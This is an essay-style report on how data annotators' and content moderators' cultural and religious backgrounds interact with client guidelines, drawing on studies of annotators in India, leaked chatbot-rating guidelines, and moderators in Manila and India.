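The annotator in Mumbai knows that some landlords there use the phrase to turn away Muslims without mentioning religion. Turning people away because of their religion, a protected attribute, is discrimination, so she chooses "Hate Speech". Both annotators have applied the rule in good faith. Their disagreement doesn't show that she is more tolerant than he is, since she may just know more about landlords in Mumbai. Her neighbour, who eats no meat for religious reasons and wants a kitchen where nobody has cooked any, might well choose "None" too.

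If the client adds a note about how landlords use the phrase, the annotator in Ohio has the same facts as the one in Mumbai. He may still hesitate over the label's name, because to him "hate" means hostility and the advertisement is polite. The annotator in Mumbai follows the definition, under which discrimination is enough. The client could settle the difference by adding another sentence to the instructions.

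But perhaps the landlord lives in the flat and is letting out two of its rooms. The two annotators may then disagree about morals for the first time. The annotator in Ohio may feel that people are entitled to choose whom they live with, for any reason, and that this shouldn't be called discrimination, while the annotator in Mumbai may feel that it is discrimination.

### How managers and engineers regard annotators' judgment

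A client could treat the Mumbai annotator's answer as information about the advertisement or as an error. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed people involved in such decisions: 25 annotators in India, ten people who managed annotation in several countries, and 12 engineers and other practitioners, mostly in the United States, who used the results. Most of the annotators labelled images for self-driving cars, so the study offers little direct evidence about hatred or obscenity, but it does show how much weight an annotator's opinion carried.

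All 25 annotators had degrees, usually in engineering. Managers said they asked for a degree as a quick way to find people who read English well and could understand what the labels were for. But understanding a label's purpose did not entitle annotators to question it. In one project, a client rejected the annotators' work because they had not separated dry grass from gravel at the roadside, although the guideline had not asked for this. An annotator pointed out that the difference could not matter where there was a fence, because the car would keep 30 centimetres away from it. The people who received this feedback attributed it to laziness.

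Another annotator described the criteria as "from the client up to their liking". Checkers reviewed every label, senior checkers reviewed a sample, and a project manager did a final check, after which accuracy was usually around 98 per cent. Annotators' suggestions rarely got past these reviewers. The one exception in the interviews concerned the client's software rather than the meaning of the labels. An annotator asked for a magnifying-glass icon, and the client added it.

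The annotators had mixed views of their expertise. Several took pride in the work because AI systems depended on it, while one said a sixth grader could do it with some training. Another wanted no training beyond detailed instructions. Managers did not agree on what expertise in annotation was. One manager in Kenya estimated that about a tenth of annotators could move into more technical jobs, which Wang and colleagues suspected was too high.

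The engineers all ranked data quality and cost as their top two concerns. Some were willing to pay an outsourcing firm more than a platform because the firm would also recruit, train and check the annotators. The engineers did not see that work as their job. This arrangement makes them less likely to hear about cases like the fence.

For *A hunt for the Snark* (2023), Kapania, Taylor and Wang interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed another 44, asking more directly about differences between annotators. The practitioners had thoughtful ideas about why annotators' backgrounds might matter, but rarely planned their datasets with that in mind, partly because they could not see whom the annotation companies hired. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), a paper on capturing disagreement in labels, quotes the study as finding that practitioners also confused diversity with bias and saw it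 as "a source of variability to be corrected".

There are practical reasons for this besides indifference. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) draws on interviews with people who build datasets. One wanted annotators with a range of beliefs and backgrounds but noted that asking about them might be illegal in some countries. Another talked about giving pictures of buildings to local labellers who knew their own culture's architecture. It is easier to recruit annotators for their cultural knowledge than for their religious beliefs.

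Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025 and argue that the field still treats disagreement between annotators as technical noise. Wang is an author of this review, *A hunt for the Snark* and *Whose AI Dream?*, and Kapania and Posada also worked on the review. Agreement among these researchers' papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams.

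### Guidelines for chatbot answers

Guidelines for rating chatbots are usually confidential, but several became public in 2025. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page guideline from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to train chatbots and whose clients include Google and OpenAI. Surge told the magazine that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. It was last updated in July 2024, and Inc. reports that contract workers received it.

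Under one rule, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people all wanting to push a "gay agenda", but should tell a good joke about gay people when asked, as long as it is "not insulting". Surge's example was a joke about straight and gay French fries. The rule leaves the rater to decide what counts as insulting. Suppose the chatbot offers a joke about two grooms who both insist on arriving late. One rater might find it affectionate, another might think it relies on a stereotype about vain gay men, and a third might consider any joke on the subject indecent. The rule excludes the third rater's objection but doesn't settle the disagreement between the other two.

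A rule about burglary leaves less to the rater's judgment. The chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may give a general explanation if the user asks how people break into office buildings. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher whom Inc. interviewed, said that annotators have to work out whether a user is curious or dangerous. Here Surge had largely done that for them, based on whether the user asks about "I" or "people", although a burglar could easily ask the second question. Raters still have to decide how general an answer must be. Advice to look for an unlocked entrance is acceptable, but a rater would have to use her own judgment about advice to try the door where employees go out to smoke.

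Surge also told workers how to use their own opinions. It said that workers who kept marking replies as unsafe when they personally thought them fine were probably "misreading the rules or overthinking it". In this passage, a rater's moral sense was a reason to doubt her reading of a rule only if it was more permissive than that reading. A devout rater could not use this advice to reject an allowed joke that she found offensive. On other points, workers had to set their opinions aside. For example, they had to mark claims that AI would take over the world as unrelated to safety, even if they believed them.

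Changes to a guideline can alter the labels even if no rater's views change. Politico obtained guidelines for annotators who check answers from Apple's AI features. MobileSyrup's (2025) summary of Politico's article says the older version listed intolerance as harmful and described it partly as "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality". The 2025 version dropped this passage and marked policies on diversity, equity and inclusion as controversial, but still listed discrimination as harmful. 9to5Mac adds that Gaza, Kashmir, Taiwan and vaccines were added to a list of sensitive topics.

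Suppose a user asks for help with a letter defending a church that does not ordain women. Under the old definition, an annotator could reasonably call the letter intolerant because the writer is reluctant to embrace equality between men and women in the priesthood, but she could also see it as an ordinary statement of religious belief. Under the new version, she still has to decide whether the letter is discriminatory, but the writer's reluctance alone is no longer enough to decide the question.

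Apple and Transperfect, the firm that employs the annotators, denied that the changes reflected a political shift. AppleInsider argued that Apple was only updating its list of sensitive topics. Whatever the motive, people above the annotators made the changes, and an annotator who followed the guidelines would have applied the old rules one month and the new ones the next.

The rules annotators follow sometimes come from a contractor rather than the company that sells the chatbot. In a spreadsheet described in Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, Surge AI allowed workers to use sources such as Harvard University and Bloomberg and told them to avoid *The New York Times* and Reddit. Anthropic said that Surge wrote the list without its involvement and that it hadn't known the list existed. If so, the contractor made some choices that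 might appear to be the client's.

Companies also publish some of their standards, but these are not necessarily what a rater sees. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public set of rules for how its models should behave, and the company acknowledges that the public version may leave out details. Meta's internal standards were available only through a leak. Willison (2025), a blogger, relayed a Reuters report on the document, which was more than 200 pages long. According to the report, it defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training chatbots, and Meta's rules had allowed bots to hold "sensual" chats with children. A contractor who thought such a chat was wrong would have been disagreeing with Meta's written standard.

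### Rules that workers may never have read

A written rule is evidence of what a client or intermediary wanted at some point, but not that a worker applied it or even read it. Most of the workers Miceli and Posada interviewed knew only a little English, but Tasksource and Clickrating gave instructions in English, and Workerhub used automatic translations that contained mistakes. Many workers put the text through Google Translate, so the intended meaning of a phrase like "racy content" may not have reached them.

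Guidelines also go out of date. In a Workerhub task that asked how "dirty" an image was, the client started sending videos before it had changed the instructions. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Transperfect counted more than 70 guideline updates in a year. An annotator who missed a few of them would be following outdated rules, and a researcher who checked her work against the latest version would misjudge it.

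In India, some companies skipped training for a new project when time was short. Annotators who joined halfway told Wang and colleagues that they had learned by sitting next to someone more experienced. They picked up that person's habits along with the client's rules, and probably could not have told the two apart. The firm in Buenos Aires, by contrast, kept records of every change that clients made to their instructions. Miceli and Posada describe these records as a form of insurance, since the firm could use them in a dispute to prove that it had followed the client's instructions.

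On the Venezuelan platforms, workers wrote guides for one another in Spanish, with translated definitions, examples and advice on how to avoid a ban. One worker explained that their guide to a hate speech task was based on experience with the task. Anyone who relied on it was following a colleague's idea of what the software would accept, which might differ from both the client's rule and their own opinion. Because the software apparently treated the most common answer as correct, it could have counted a guide's mistakes as correct if enough workers followed it.

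## Ethnography and film in Manila: moderators who speak of sin, duty and cleaning

Some content moderators in Manila describe deleting posts as a fight against sin. Their faith may determine which posts they delete. Or they may find religious meaning in applying a California company's rules, in which case an atheist in the same job would delete the same posts.

Much of what outsiders know about these moderators comes from two works. Sarah T. Roberts, an American scholar who studies the internet industry, interviewed some of them for her book *Behind the Screen* (2019). Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck, two German theatre directors, filmed others for their documentary *The Cleaners* (2018). Roberts had pointed the directors towards the Philippines and was involved in the film, so the two works are not independent.

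### Five workers in Eastwood City

In Manila, Roberts interviewed five workers in Eastwood City, a business district that caters to foreign companies, according to Akgul's London School of Economics review of her book. They met at a café near a monument to the city's outsourcing workers, according to *The Internet’s Invisible Cleanup Crew* in Jacobin. Many moderators in Manila work at night, while Americans are awake. Restaurants below their offices start happy hour at seven in the morning, according to *Meet the people who scar themselves to clean up our social media* in Maclean's.

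The five moderated profiles for a dating app that had millions of users. One of them, whom Roberts calls Drake Pineda, had a quota of 150 items an hour, and a colleague remembered when it was 100. The increase cut the time for each profile from 36 seconds to 24. They blamed cheaper competition from India, and their team had shrunk from 105 people to 24. Akgul's account of the chapter doesn't mention religion. He was mainly interested in labour, so his silence on religion is weak evidence that the five never mentioned it, but they don't seem to have seen the job as a calling. Jacobin reports that the Filipino workers Roberts met turned to moderation when better call-centre jobs weren't available.

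Moderators in Manila also judge posts from other cultures more than most moderators do. In India and the United States, moderators mostly see posts from their own country. Those in Manila see posts from all over the world, in up to ten languages they do not speak, according to a 2019 *Washington Post* investigation that the South China Morning Post ran as *In the Philippines, content moderators at YouTube, Facebook and Twitter*. The media scholar Jonathan Corpus Ong described this cultural distance as an obstacle in an interview with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure.

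Roberts (2016), in *Commercial Content Moderation*, explained that moderators have to imagine an audience they have never met and adopt its values, even where their own differ. A woman in Manila who thinks unmarried couples should not kiss in public, for example, may have to decide whether a photograph would upset people in Toronto. Roberts concluded that company rules supersede moderators' own moral codes, and a moderator who had become a manager told her that the job meant putting aside one's personal beliefs and morality. A manager would naturally describe the job that way, but Roberts also reported a case in which a moderator tried not to put theirs aside.

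Max Breen, a 24-year-old American, moderated videos at a Silicon Valley company that Roberts calls MegaTech. The company did not treat blackface as hate speech by default, and Breen thought it should. He raised this with the policy team at their regular meetings and had, by his own count, "probably ten meltdowns" about it. The team always listened but never changed the policy. Breen worked on site and spoke the same language as the people who wrote the rules, but he still had to leave up videos he considered racist. A moderator employed by an outsourcing firm in Manila would have had much less chance of changing a rule.

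At an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Behind the Screen*, someone in the audience asked Roberts whether moderators were evangelical Christians and how companies controlled what they did. Roberts answered that headquarters sends moderators detailed rules. They must delete an image if flesh tones fill more than a certain share of it. The rules allow an exposed nipple only if the woman is breastfeeding and the picture is not "sexualized". Roberts said companies expected workers to have very little agency.

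The last part of that rule leaves more room for interpretation than she suggested. Suppose a mother is breastfeeding in a silk nightgown and looking straight at the camera. Two moderators who know the rule by heart can still disagree about whether the picture is sexualised, and their upbringing might well be the reason.

### The American sin-eater

The best-known religious image in Roberts's research came from an American woman who moderated comments for a news site and called herself a sin-eater. In English and Welsh folklore, a sin-eater was a poor villager who ate bread passed over the body of a richer neighbour. Eating the bread transferred the neighbour's sins to the villager, who bore the consequences while the neighbour went to heaven. The moderator felt she was doing something similar with racist, misogynist and homophobic comments. Although she worked part-time, she would leave restaurant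 tables to check the site because she feared that other people would see comments she had not yet removed.

She seems to be the woman Akgul's review calls Melinda Graham, who moderated comments at "YouNews" in 2007 and 2008. Graham told Roberts she was queer, working-class and an atheist. If they are the same person, an atheist used a religious image to describe her work, and a researcher who heard only the phrase could easily have mistaken her for a Christian.

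The sins Graham had in mind were insults against women, black people and gay people, and she belonged to some of these groups herself. A conservative Catholic might call a nude photograph sinful and see nothing wrong with a comment condemning gay marriage. So a researcher can infer little from the word "sin" about which posts a moderator would remove if the choice were hers. Graham's choices were not entirely her own, since managers warned her that they didn't want users to think the site was censoring them.

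In *The Internet's Invisible Sin-Eaters* (2014), Roberts told Chen that the moderators she had met in North America also had "a real sense of altruism" about their work. Filipino moderators who feel they are protecting strangers may therefore get that feeling from the job as much as from church.

### Who said what in *The Cleaners*

The film *The Cleaners* features five unnamed Filipino moderators. Cabana's *The Cleaners (2018)*, a review for a Filipino newspaper in Canada, notes that one of them defined the job as finding and eliminating "sin". Block, one of the film's directors, said in an interview for No Film School's article *The Cleaners* that for most of the workers the directors had talked to, the job was "like a religious mission" and that they were freeing the world from its sins. This is a director's account, and it includes workers who do not appear in the film.

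The article also describes a devout Catholic woman who deleted a nude painting of Donald Trump and a photograph of a refugee child who had drowned in the Mediterranean. It reports that she saw her job as a battle against sin and compared it to the efforts of Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, to keep the country safe.

In other reports, the details about this woman belong to at least two people. *‘Cyber cleaners’ in PH* (2018), from the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, attributes the comparison with Duterte to a man, who also looked through photographs of people killed in drug-related violence and went to a party with other Duterte supporters. The Los Angeles Times' *Chilling documentary ‘The Cleaners’ explores the costs of a corporately sanitized Internet* also describes the Duterte supporter as a man. It mentions a deeply religious upbringing only for a different moderator,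 a woman who found herself increasingly drawn to the sexual material she had to check. No Film School probably merged the two, in which case its claim about who deleted the painting and the photograph is also unreliable.

The Duterte supporter's politics affected how he felt about his work. Duterte had encouraged a violent anti-drug campaign in which thousands of people died, and the moderator said that he was doing for the internet what the president was doing for the country. But he also compared moderation to "being a sniper—targeting users who are breaking rules of the application". Even in this comparison, he chooses his targets by the platform's rules. An opponent of Duterte who applied those rules with less enthusiasm might have removed the same posts.

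The directors could not film inside a working moderation office, so they used one that had closed. One moderator also demonstrated the job on his laptop at home, deciding within two seconds whether to delete or ignore each picture. These scenes may convey the speed of the work well, but they are poor evidence of how moderators decide under supervision, because decisions made in an empty office don't affect anyone's accuracy score.

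### Did the rules already require the deletions?

The Trump painting, by the American artist Illma Gore, disappeared from Facebook in 2016. Facebook's public standards, revised in March 2015, banned photographs of people displaying their genitals but allowed photographs of paintings and sculptures of nude figures. Those standards did not require a moderator to delete the painting.

But moderators worked from longer internal rules. Breen said that MegaTech kept its rules secret because users would otherwise find ways around them. If Facebook had a rule about flesh tones like the one Roberts described, a moderator could have deleted the painting without thinking about art or modesty. A moderator in a hurry might also have mistaken it for a photograph or considered it bullying of Trump.

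A moderator's own modesty is still more likely to have mattered here than in the other cases, since the public rule pointed toward allowing the painting. But the film does not seem to include an explanation from the person responsible. The Inquirer reports that one of the moderators, "without directly addressing" the painting, said the aim was to keep the platform as healthy as possible, which is not a specifically religious reason.

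The photograph of the drowned child is harder to judge. If someone posted it on Facebook, the public standards did not require its removal either. They allowed people to share graphic images to raise awareness of problems such as human rights abuses, but not to celebrate violence. To apply these standards properly, a moderator has to work out why someone posted the picture, and she may have only a few seconds and a caption in a language she can't read. The internal rule may also have been stricter for pictures of dead children.

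Faith would not have settled whether she should delete the photograph, because one devout Catholic might delete it out of respect for the child and another might keep it because she thinks comfortable people ought to see how refugees die. Executives had to make similar distinctions. Nicole Wong, who had worked on content policy at Google, explained in the film why she would allow a photograph of Saddam Hussein's hanging but not footage of people desecrating his body.

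A literal ban on nudity would cover the photographs of naked prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq. To make an exception, a moderator would need to know that the photographs are famous evidence of torture. They became public in 2004, when a moderator aged 20 in 2017 would have been about seven, so she might not recognise them whatever her religion.

Rules probably explain another set of deletions better than faith. Airwars, a group in London, was trying to archive videos of air strikes in Syria and the civilians they killed, but platforms kept removing the footage. According to the Los Angeles Times, the videos had been marked as terrorist propaganda. In Fortmann's *In the Philippines Content Moderators Cleanse the Sins of the Digital World*, an interview with both directors, Riesewieck agreed that the US Department of Homeland Security had helped write the material on global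 terrorism that moderators worked from. He didn't say how he knew. If he was right, a moderator who removed a video of a bombed street because an armed group's flag was visible may have been following American security policy.

### Were moderators hired for their beliefs?

Riesewieck told Fortmann that moderators' decisions were "pure interpretation" and that companies chose moderators for their "mindset and personality". The introduction to the interview more specifically describes companies selecting moderators for Catholic and capitalist fervour. If companies did select moderators this way, they would share responsibility for any Catholic strictness in their decisions.

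The directors' evidence was a promotional video from an outsourcing company. The company presented Filipino values as similar to Western ones because Spain had ruled the Philippines for 300 years and the United States had then shaped it for about a century. Riesewieck summed up the message as a promise to clients that Filipinos knew their moral limits. Both directors thought this was untrue, since most Filipinos grow up with a much more intense Christianity.

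The video advertised the company's closeness to American values to clients, but it does not show that the company selected individual workers for their faith. A company that made this promise would have had good reason to avoid unusually strict moderators, because they would delete pictures that the client allowed. American firms made similar appeals. Roberts mentioned one in Iowa that sold its workers' background as part of the service, with the slogan "Outsource to Iowa, not India".

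Riesewieck himself put the Christian share of the population at 90 per cent, so a company in Manila that hired applicants at random would have had a mostly Christian workforce. To find out whether companies preferred devout applicants, a researcher would need to know what the companies asked in interviews or how the people they hired differed from those they rejected.

Firms might have had a different reason to want religious workers. Block described a culture that values sacrifice highly, where a few worshippers have themselves nailed to crosses at Easter. He thought many moderators could not have done the job without a story about suffering for the world's salvation. If he is right, faith helps people to keep watching beheadings and child abuse, and an employer might value that even if faith did not affect which videos they deleted.

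Cabana complained that the film had "a weird blind spot" about religion, because the directors let a moderator speak of sin and did not ask her more about it. They could have asked whether she had ever wanted to delete something the rules allowed, and what she had done about it. Her answer would have helped separate her reasons for doing the job from her reasons for a particular decision, which the directors tend to mix in their interviews.

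### Cleaning other people's mess

For some moderators, the language of cleaning had more to do with poverty than with religion. A young woman in the film said that her parents had told her to study hard so that she would not end up cleaning someone else's garbage. Wan (2021) connects this warning with the woman's job, another kind of dirty work, in which she cleans up foreign companies' platforms from an office in Manila.

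Roberts's *Digital Refuse* draws a similar connection, opening with an attempt to unload illegal Canadian garbage in the Philippines. Discard Studies' *No insides on the outsides* (2019) applies the study of waste to *The Cleaners* and describes moderation as keeping feeds free of whatever violates a platform's terms of use. By that definition, the company decides what is dirty, and a blackface video that MegaTech's policy allowed counts as clean even though Breen found it disgusting.

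In *Circuits of Care*, Marte-Wood and Dimatulac Santos (2021) describe moderation as care work, the latest stage in a long American dependence on Filipino care workers. Filipino nurses have staffed American hospitals for decades, and moderators now look after Americans from a distance by removing disturbing posts from their feeds. Marte-Wood and Dimatulac Santos also argue that moderators are demanding recognition for this invisible care.

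The Washington Post interviewed 14 current and former moderators in Manila. Several described themselves in similar terms, as silent heroes who protected Americans from the ills of their own society. They had become so absorbed in this duty that they spent free time finding and reporting harmful posts. The American sin-eater had done much the same at dinner, so the habit doesn't need an explanation specific to the Philippines. But a Filipino tradition of care work may help explain why these moderators spoke of protecting Americans in particular.

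A sense of care could affect moderators' decisions as well as their morale. A moderator who sees herself as a protector may worry more about leaving up a harmful video than about deleting a harmless one, so she may delete when unsure. Another who also sees her work as care might hesitate to silence someone who is asking for help, for example by posting about self-harm. The care-work reading is an interpretation of an industry and its history, and it does not predict which effect would be stronger.

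Baek (2022) focuses less on the workers' own view of the job. His thesis describes subcontracted Filipinos as a "racialized media filter" that Facebook uses to control what flows through its network, and he traces the arrangement to colonial and racist ideas. He too attributes the work's location in Manila to a long history with the United States, but we can't infer from that history whether a Filipino moderator and an American one would delete the same picture.

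### Prayer, humour and going for coffee with colleagues

The clearest example of religious practice in the Washington Post's interviews comes from Lester, a 33-year-old who had moderated for YouTube and Twitter through contractors. A year after quitting, he still went to a chapel in a shopping mall every week, where he and a church brother asked God to "white out" the images in his memory. At work he had faced questions such as whether someone was touching a child's genitals on purpose or by accident, which anyone might find hard to tell from a video. He prayed to cope with what he had seen, and did not say that prayer had helped him answer such questions.

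Researchers in the Philippines have since asked other moderators how they cope. For the undergraduate thesis *Rated SPG*, Nangan, Antaran and colleagues (2024) interviewed five people who had moderated TikTok for more than a year. The moderators mentioned support from colleagues and employers, self-care routines and money. For *Sa Likod ng Screen*, Santos, Villegas and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten moderators in Cebu City, each with at least two years' experience. These moderators relied on their peers, humour, leisure, wellness programmes and a clear boundary between work and home.

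Neither abstract mentions prayer. Some of these 15 people may well have prayed, and the researchers could have classed that as self-care, but faith does not appear to have been central to what they said. Both teams set out to study mental health, not how moderators decide whether to delete a post.

Roberts's Manila interviews, the film, the Post's investigation and these two studies cover at most 39 moderators, in a country with thousands. These moderators were not a random sample, and a film-maker has an obvious reason to prefer those who talk about sin. It would be risky to conclude from these sources that Filipino moderators generally see their work as a religious duty. The sources do show that some moderators find the work meaningful for religious, political or professional reasons, and that others mainly want a steady salary.

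People in the Philippines who train AI models are a separate group from the moderators. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* reports on another Washington Post investigation, for which reporters interviewed 36 current and former freelancers who did this work. It often paid less than the minimum wage. Low pay may make these workers hurry, but we can't infer from it what they consider sinful. Researchers also can't assume that what moderators say holds for people who compare chatbots' answers, since a client may want a rater's own opinion.

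### How a devout moderator could depart from the rules

Moderators in Manila had some opportunity to follow their consciences. According to the Los Angeles Times review, supervisors evaluated only a small percentage of their work. In *Better in Moderation*, a legal analysis of the job's hazards, Abuel (2024) says moderators act on their interpretation of the client's policies. But she describes pressure to meet accuracy targets, and workers who missed them could lose their jobs or chances of promotion.

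Spot checks like these catch frequent departures from the rules more easily than occasional ones. Suppose a moderator makes 500 decisions a day, five days a week, and reviewers check three per cent of them at random. If she deletes one permitted picture a day because it offends her, they will take about 33 working days, on average, to find the first one. If she deletes 20 a day, they will find about three a week, and her score will soon fall. She can therefore make an occasional exception for her faith without much risk, but she can't easily enforce a Catholic standard of modesty across her whole queue.

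The exceptions matter a good deal to an artist whose painting is deleted, but they would have less effect on a filter trained on millions of decisions, unless many moderators made the same ones. That could happen in a city where most moderators grew up in the same church, and reviewers who grew up in it too might not count such deletions as mistakes.

Moderators' convictions can also change on the job. Lester had never seen bestiality or incest before he became a moderator. He later searched for such material at night, felt ashamed of it, and said everything had become "normalised" for him. The religious woman in *The Cleaners* was also drawn to the sexual images she had to check. Both might still have called these things sinful while reacting to them quite differently than they had in their first week. A researcher who asked only about their beliefs would miss the change.

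Platforms could test the influence of faith directly by giving moderators in Manila and Iowa the same posts and the same rules, then asking them to explain their decisions where they differed. Ideally, the posts would include some that the rules clearly allow but a conservative Catholic would dislike, such as Gore's painting. If the devout moderators in Manila left those posts up as often as everyone else, their talk of sin would be a poor guide to what they delete.

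## Interviews with moderators in India and in under-served languages: culture or working conditions

One person Roberts interviewed for her research on moderation complained about a team in India that kept removing pictures of people in bikinis, although the platform's rules allowed them. This person blamed culture, and thought that rules based on American or Western European norms didn't work there. Others told Roberts that the cultural difference had been "such a disaster" that they had to cancel the outsourcing.

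Sabrina Ahmad (2019), in *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator*, retells the bikini story because she thinks such accusations are mostly unfounded. She had spent a year at the Oxford Internet Institute interviewing Indian moderators, executives at Indian moderation firms, and policy specialists at American platforms that send work to India. She argues that people often blame culture for faults that lie in a platform's own policies.

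Her retelling doesn't include how many pictures the team removed or what the moderators said about it. They may have thought the pictures indecent, removed them in a hurry because software had flagged bare skin, or guessed wrongly what the client would accept. Their upbringing could have misled them about what Americans tolerate, but a sentence in the guideline might have corrected that.

### The case against blaming culture

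Sabrina Ahmad begins her argument with training. Aditya, an executive at an Indian firm (the interviewees' names are pseudonyms), said moderators had three weeks of training before joining a live project, and trainers taught those with American clients about American culture. Kirit, a moderator, described guidelines of 80 to 90 pages and a daily quality report. He said some clients were unhappy because some employees were better than others.

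She concludes that this training prepares moderators for most of what they see, but not always for sexual content. Samantha, who moderated for a large video platform, said her company had removed its India team because cultural norms were different. The team would object to a video as too sexual, and Samantha and her colleagues couldn't see why, since the woman was clothed.

Ahmad replies that the policies may be at fault even here. American moderators also find the big platforms' rules hard to follow, and Facebook's reviewers often reach different decisions about hate speech. People blame Indian moderators' mistakes on Indian culture, rather than on the complicated guidelines or poor training they blame for moderators' mistakes in general.

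This double standard is a good reason to distrust the complaints, but it doesn't show how often Indian moderators were wrong, or why. Ahmad writes that Indian moderators are no more prone to bias than moderators elsewhere. Showing that would require error rates from at least two countries, and neither she nor the people who complained gave any. Aditya had a commercial reason to praise his firm's training. If moderators need lessons in American culture before they can apply American rules, then without those lessons their own culture would presumably affect their decisions.

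Samantha's account supports the bikini story, but the two may not be independent. Some of Roberts's interviewees had also given up on an Indian team, and Ahmad doesn't name the companies, so all of these people could have been talking about the same one.

Another of Ahmad's examples is more about judging age than about decency. In 2016, a former YouTube moderator described a video of schoolboys fighting. The rules banned footage of minors in fights, but the Indian team took the boys for adults and left the video up, which made it more lenient than the client. People may find it hard to guess the age of boys from another country, whether they grew up in Pune or Ohio.

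The platforms' rules also reflect the upbringing of the people who wrote them. Type Investigations (2016) describes the small team that reviewed flagged videos in YouTube's early years and developed standards as it went. The team's guiding question was "Can I share this video with my family?" The answer depends on the family, so a moderator in Lucknow who asked herself the same question and removed a bikini picture would be using the team's method but reaching a different answer.

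### Nineteen seconds an item

Sana Ahmad, a different researcher with the same surname, studied how Indian outsourcing firms organise moderation. She describes three and a half months of fieldwork in *Within and Without* (2019) and gives a fuller analysis in *Who moderates my social media?* (2023). The later study draws on 35 interviews, nine of them with moderators and the rest mainly with managers, trade unions and civil society groups.

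She found that clients controlled policies and training but left wages and discipline to the outsourcing firms. Their contracts set targets for how much content moderators should review and how long it should take. Moderators who missed their targets first got a warning, then were moved to simpler work, and eventually lost their jobs. Many moderators were recent graduates in their first job, which they hoped would lead to a career in technology.

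Moderators' authority varied by contract. Some could delete a post and ban its author. Others could only tag a post with the policy it seemed to break, and a quality analyst or team leader might make the final decision. Removing a bikini picture would then depend on whether someone more senior accepted the tag, and not only on one moderator's sense of decency.

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, looked more closely at moderators' decisions than Sana Ahmad, who did not set out to test whether culture affects them. They interviewed 16 moderators in India and watched some of them at work over shared screens. According to *Judgement call* (2025), a University of Queensland press release about the study, these moderators routinely had to review around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift. The researchers' own summary, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators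 directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), adds that the moderators had to be at least 95 per cent accurate.

A moderator who reviews 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift has about 19 seconds for each, or about 17 if the shift includes an hour's break. She has to take in the item, remember the relevant part of a long guideline and click through her decision in less time than a 30-second video takes to play at normal speed.

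This is an average, so she can spend longer on some items than on others. If 1,400 of the items are obvious and take 12 seconds each, she has two minutes for each of the other hundred. That is long enough to ask whether a joke is cruel, or whether she dislikes a picture for reasons the client wouldn't share. But the moderators in the study tended to do the quick items first and leave the complicated ones.

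The number of steps an action required could influence what happened to a post. On one platform, a moderator needed four steps to de-rank a post (show it to fewer people) but only two to remove it. A 28-year-old audio moderator said she would never recommend de-ranking because it took time. She skipped the posts that needed it, so some impersonations stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with them. The press release also describes moderators removing such posts altogether because that was quicker.

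Another moderator's supervisor told her to delete every word on a profile that the software had highlighted in yellow, and the researchers watched her do so without considering the context. If software highlighted bare skin in the same way, a moderator following the same kind of instruction could remove every bikini picture in her queue without finding any of them indecent. Her mistakes would all be unnecessary removals, which would look like prudishness to a colleague abroad.

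A moderator's own morals still affect her decisions when she works this fast, and the speed may even give her first reaction more influence. If she disapproves of a bikini, for example, she needs time to remember that the client doesn't mind. Chatterjee and colleagues list "subjective perceptions" among four processes that shape a decision, along with recognising patterns, drawing on shared knowledge and finding efficient ways to work. They conclude that moderators aim for plausible decisions rather than consistent ones. A moderator might therefore settle for a decision she could defend, without checking whether she treated a similar post the same way last week.

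Quick decisions can also become habits. Moderators in the study reduced long guidelines to a short list of dos and don'ts, mostly clear violations that were easy to remember. Suppose a new moderator removes a few swimsuit pictures because they make her uncomfortable, and nobody corrects her. She might add "no swimsuits" to her list and keep applying it out of habit long after the pictures have stopped making her uncomfortable.

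The accuracy target might not expose this. A moderator who handles 1,500 items a day can make 75 mistakes and still meet a 95 per cent target. If 30 of those items are bikini pictures that the rules permit, she can remove them all and still score 98 per cent, provided she gets everything else right. A client would have to check swimwear decisions separately to notice.

Kataria (2026) similarly reports, in *Commercial Content Moderation (CCM)*, a thesis based on focus groups, interviews and observation, that Indian moderators found it harder to perform well on complex or unfamiliar posts, partly because they had to look things up. They got used to simple posts, even disturbing ones, and came to perform steadily on them. Kataria works for Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, which presumably helped her get access but also gives her a stake in the subject. If she is right, a team should find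 bikini pictures easy after a few weeks, and one that still got them wrong had probably learned the wrong rule.

### When moderators know too little about a place

People who complained about the Indian teams thought that moderators relied too much on their own culture. Elsewhere, moderators often know too little about the culture they are judging. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), written for the American advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, compared moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, an indigenous language group of the Andes. The researchers interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company staff, academics and creators, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

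A moderator in Tunisia might get posts from the Gulf, in a dialect she knows less well. Outsourcing firms in East Africa mostly hire people from the country where they are based, to avoid visa problems, so Kenyans moderate much of what Tanzanians write. The Kenyan moderators also review English posts from the United States, Britain and Canada. Quechua varieties differ greatly, but some large platforms expect a few speakers to cover them all.

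Some moderators reviewed Tamil posts that software had translated into English, without knowing what the original language was. Tech Policy Press reports that some moderators who don't speak a post's language have to translate it into English themselves. Translation may turn a vicious Tamil insult into a bland English sentence, and a moderator who doesn't recognise the insult can't use her moral sense to judge it.

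Other moderators understood a post but had no rule against it. Platforms translated their policies from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, and some of the offensive terms in the policies were irrelevant to Quechua speakers. Former moderators said that harmful posts stayed up because the Quechua words had no Spanish equivalent and so didn't clearly break any policy. These moderators were the experts on the language but had little power to change the rules.

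Tamil users described a similar gap, saying that platforms ignored caste harassment because their American policies didn't mention caste. An Indian moderator might recognise a caste slur and still leave it up because the policy has no category for it.

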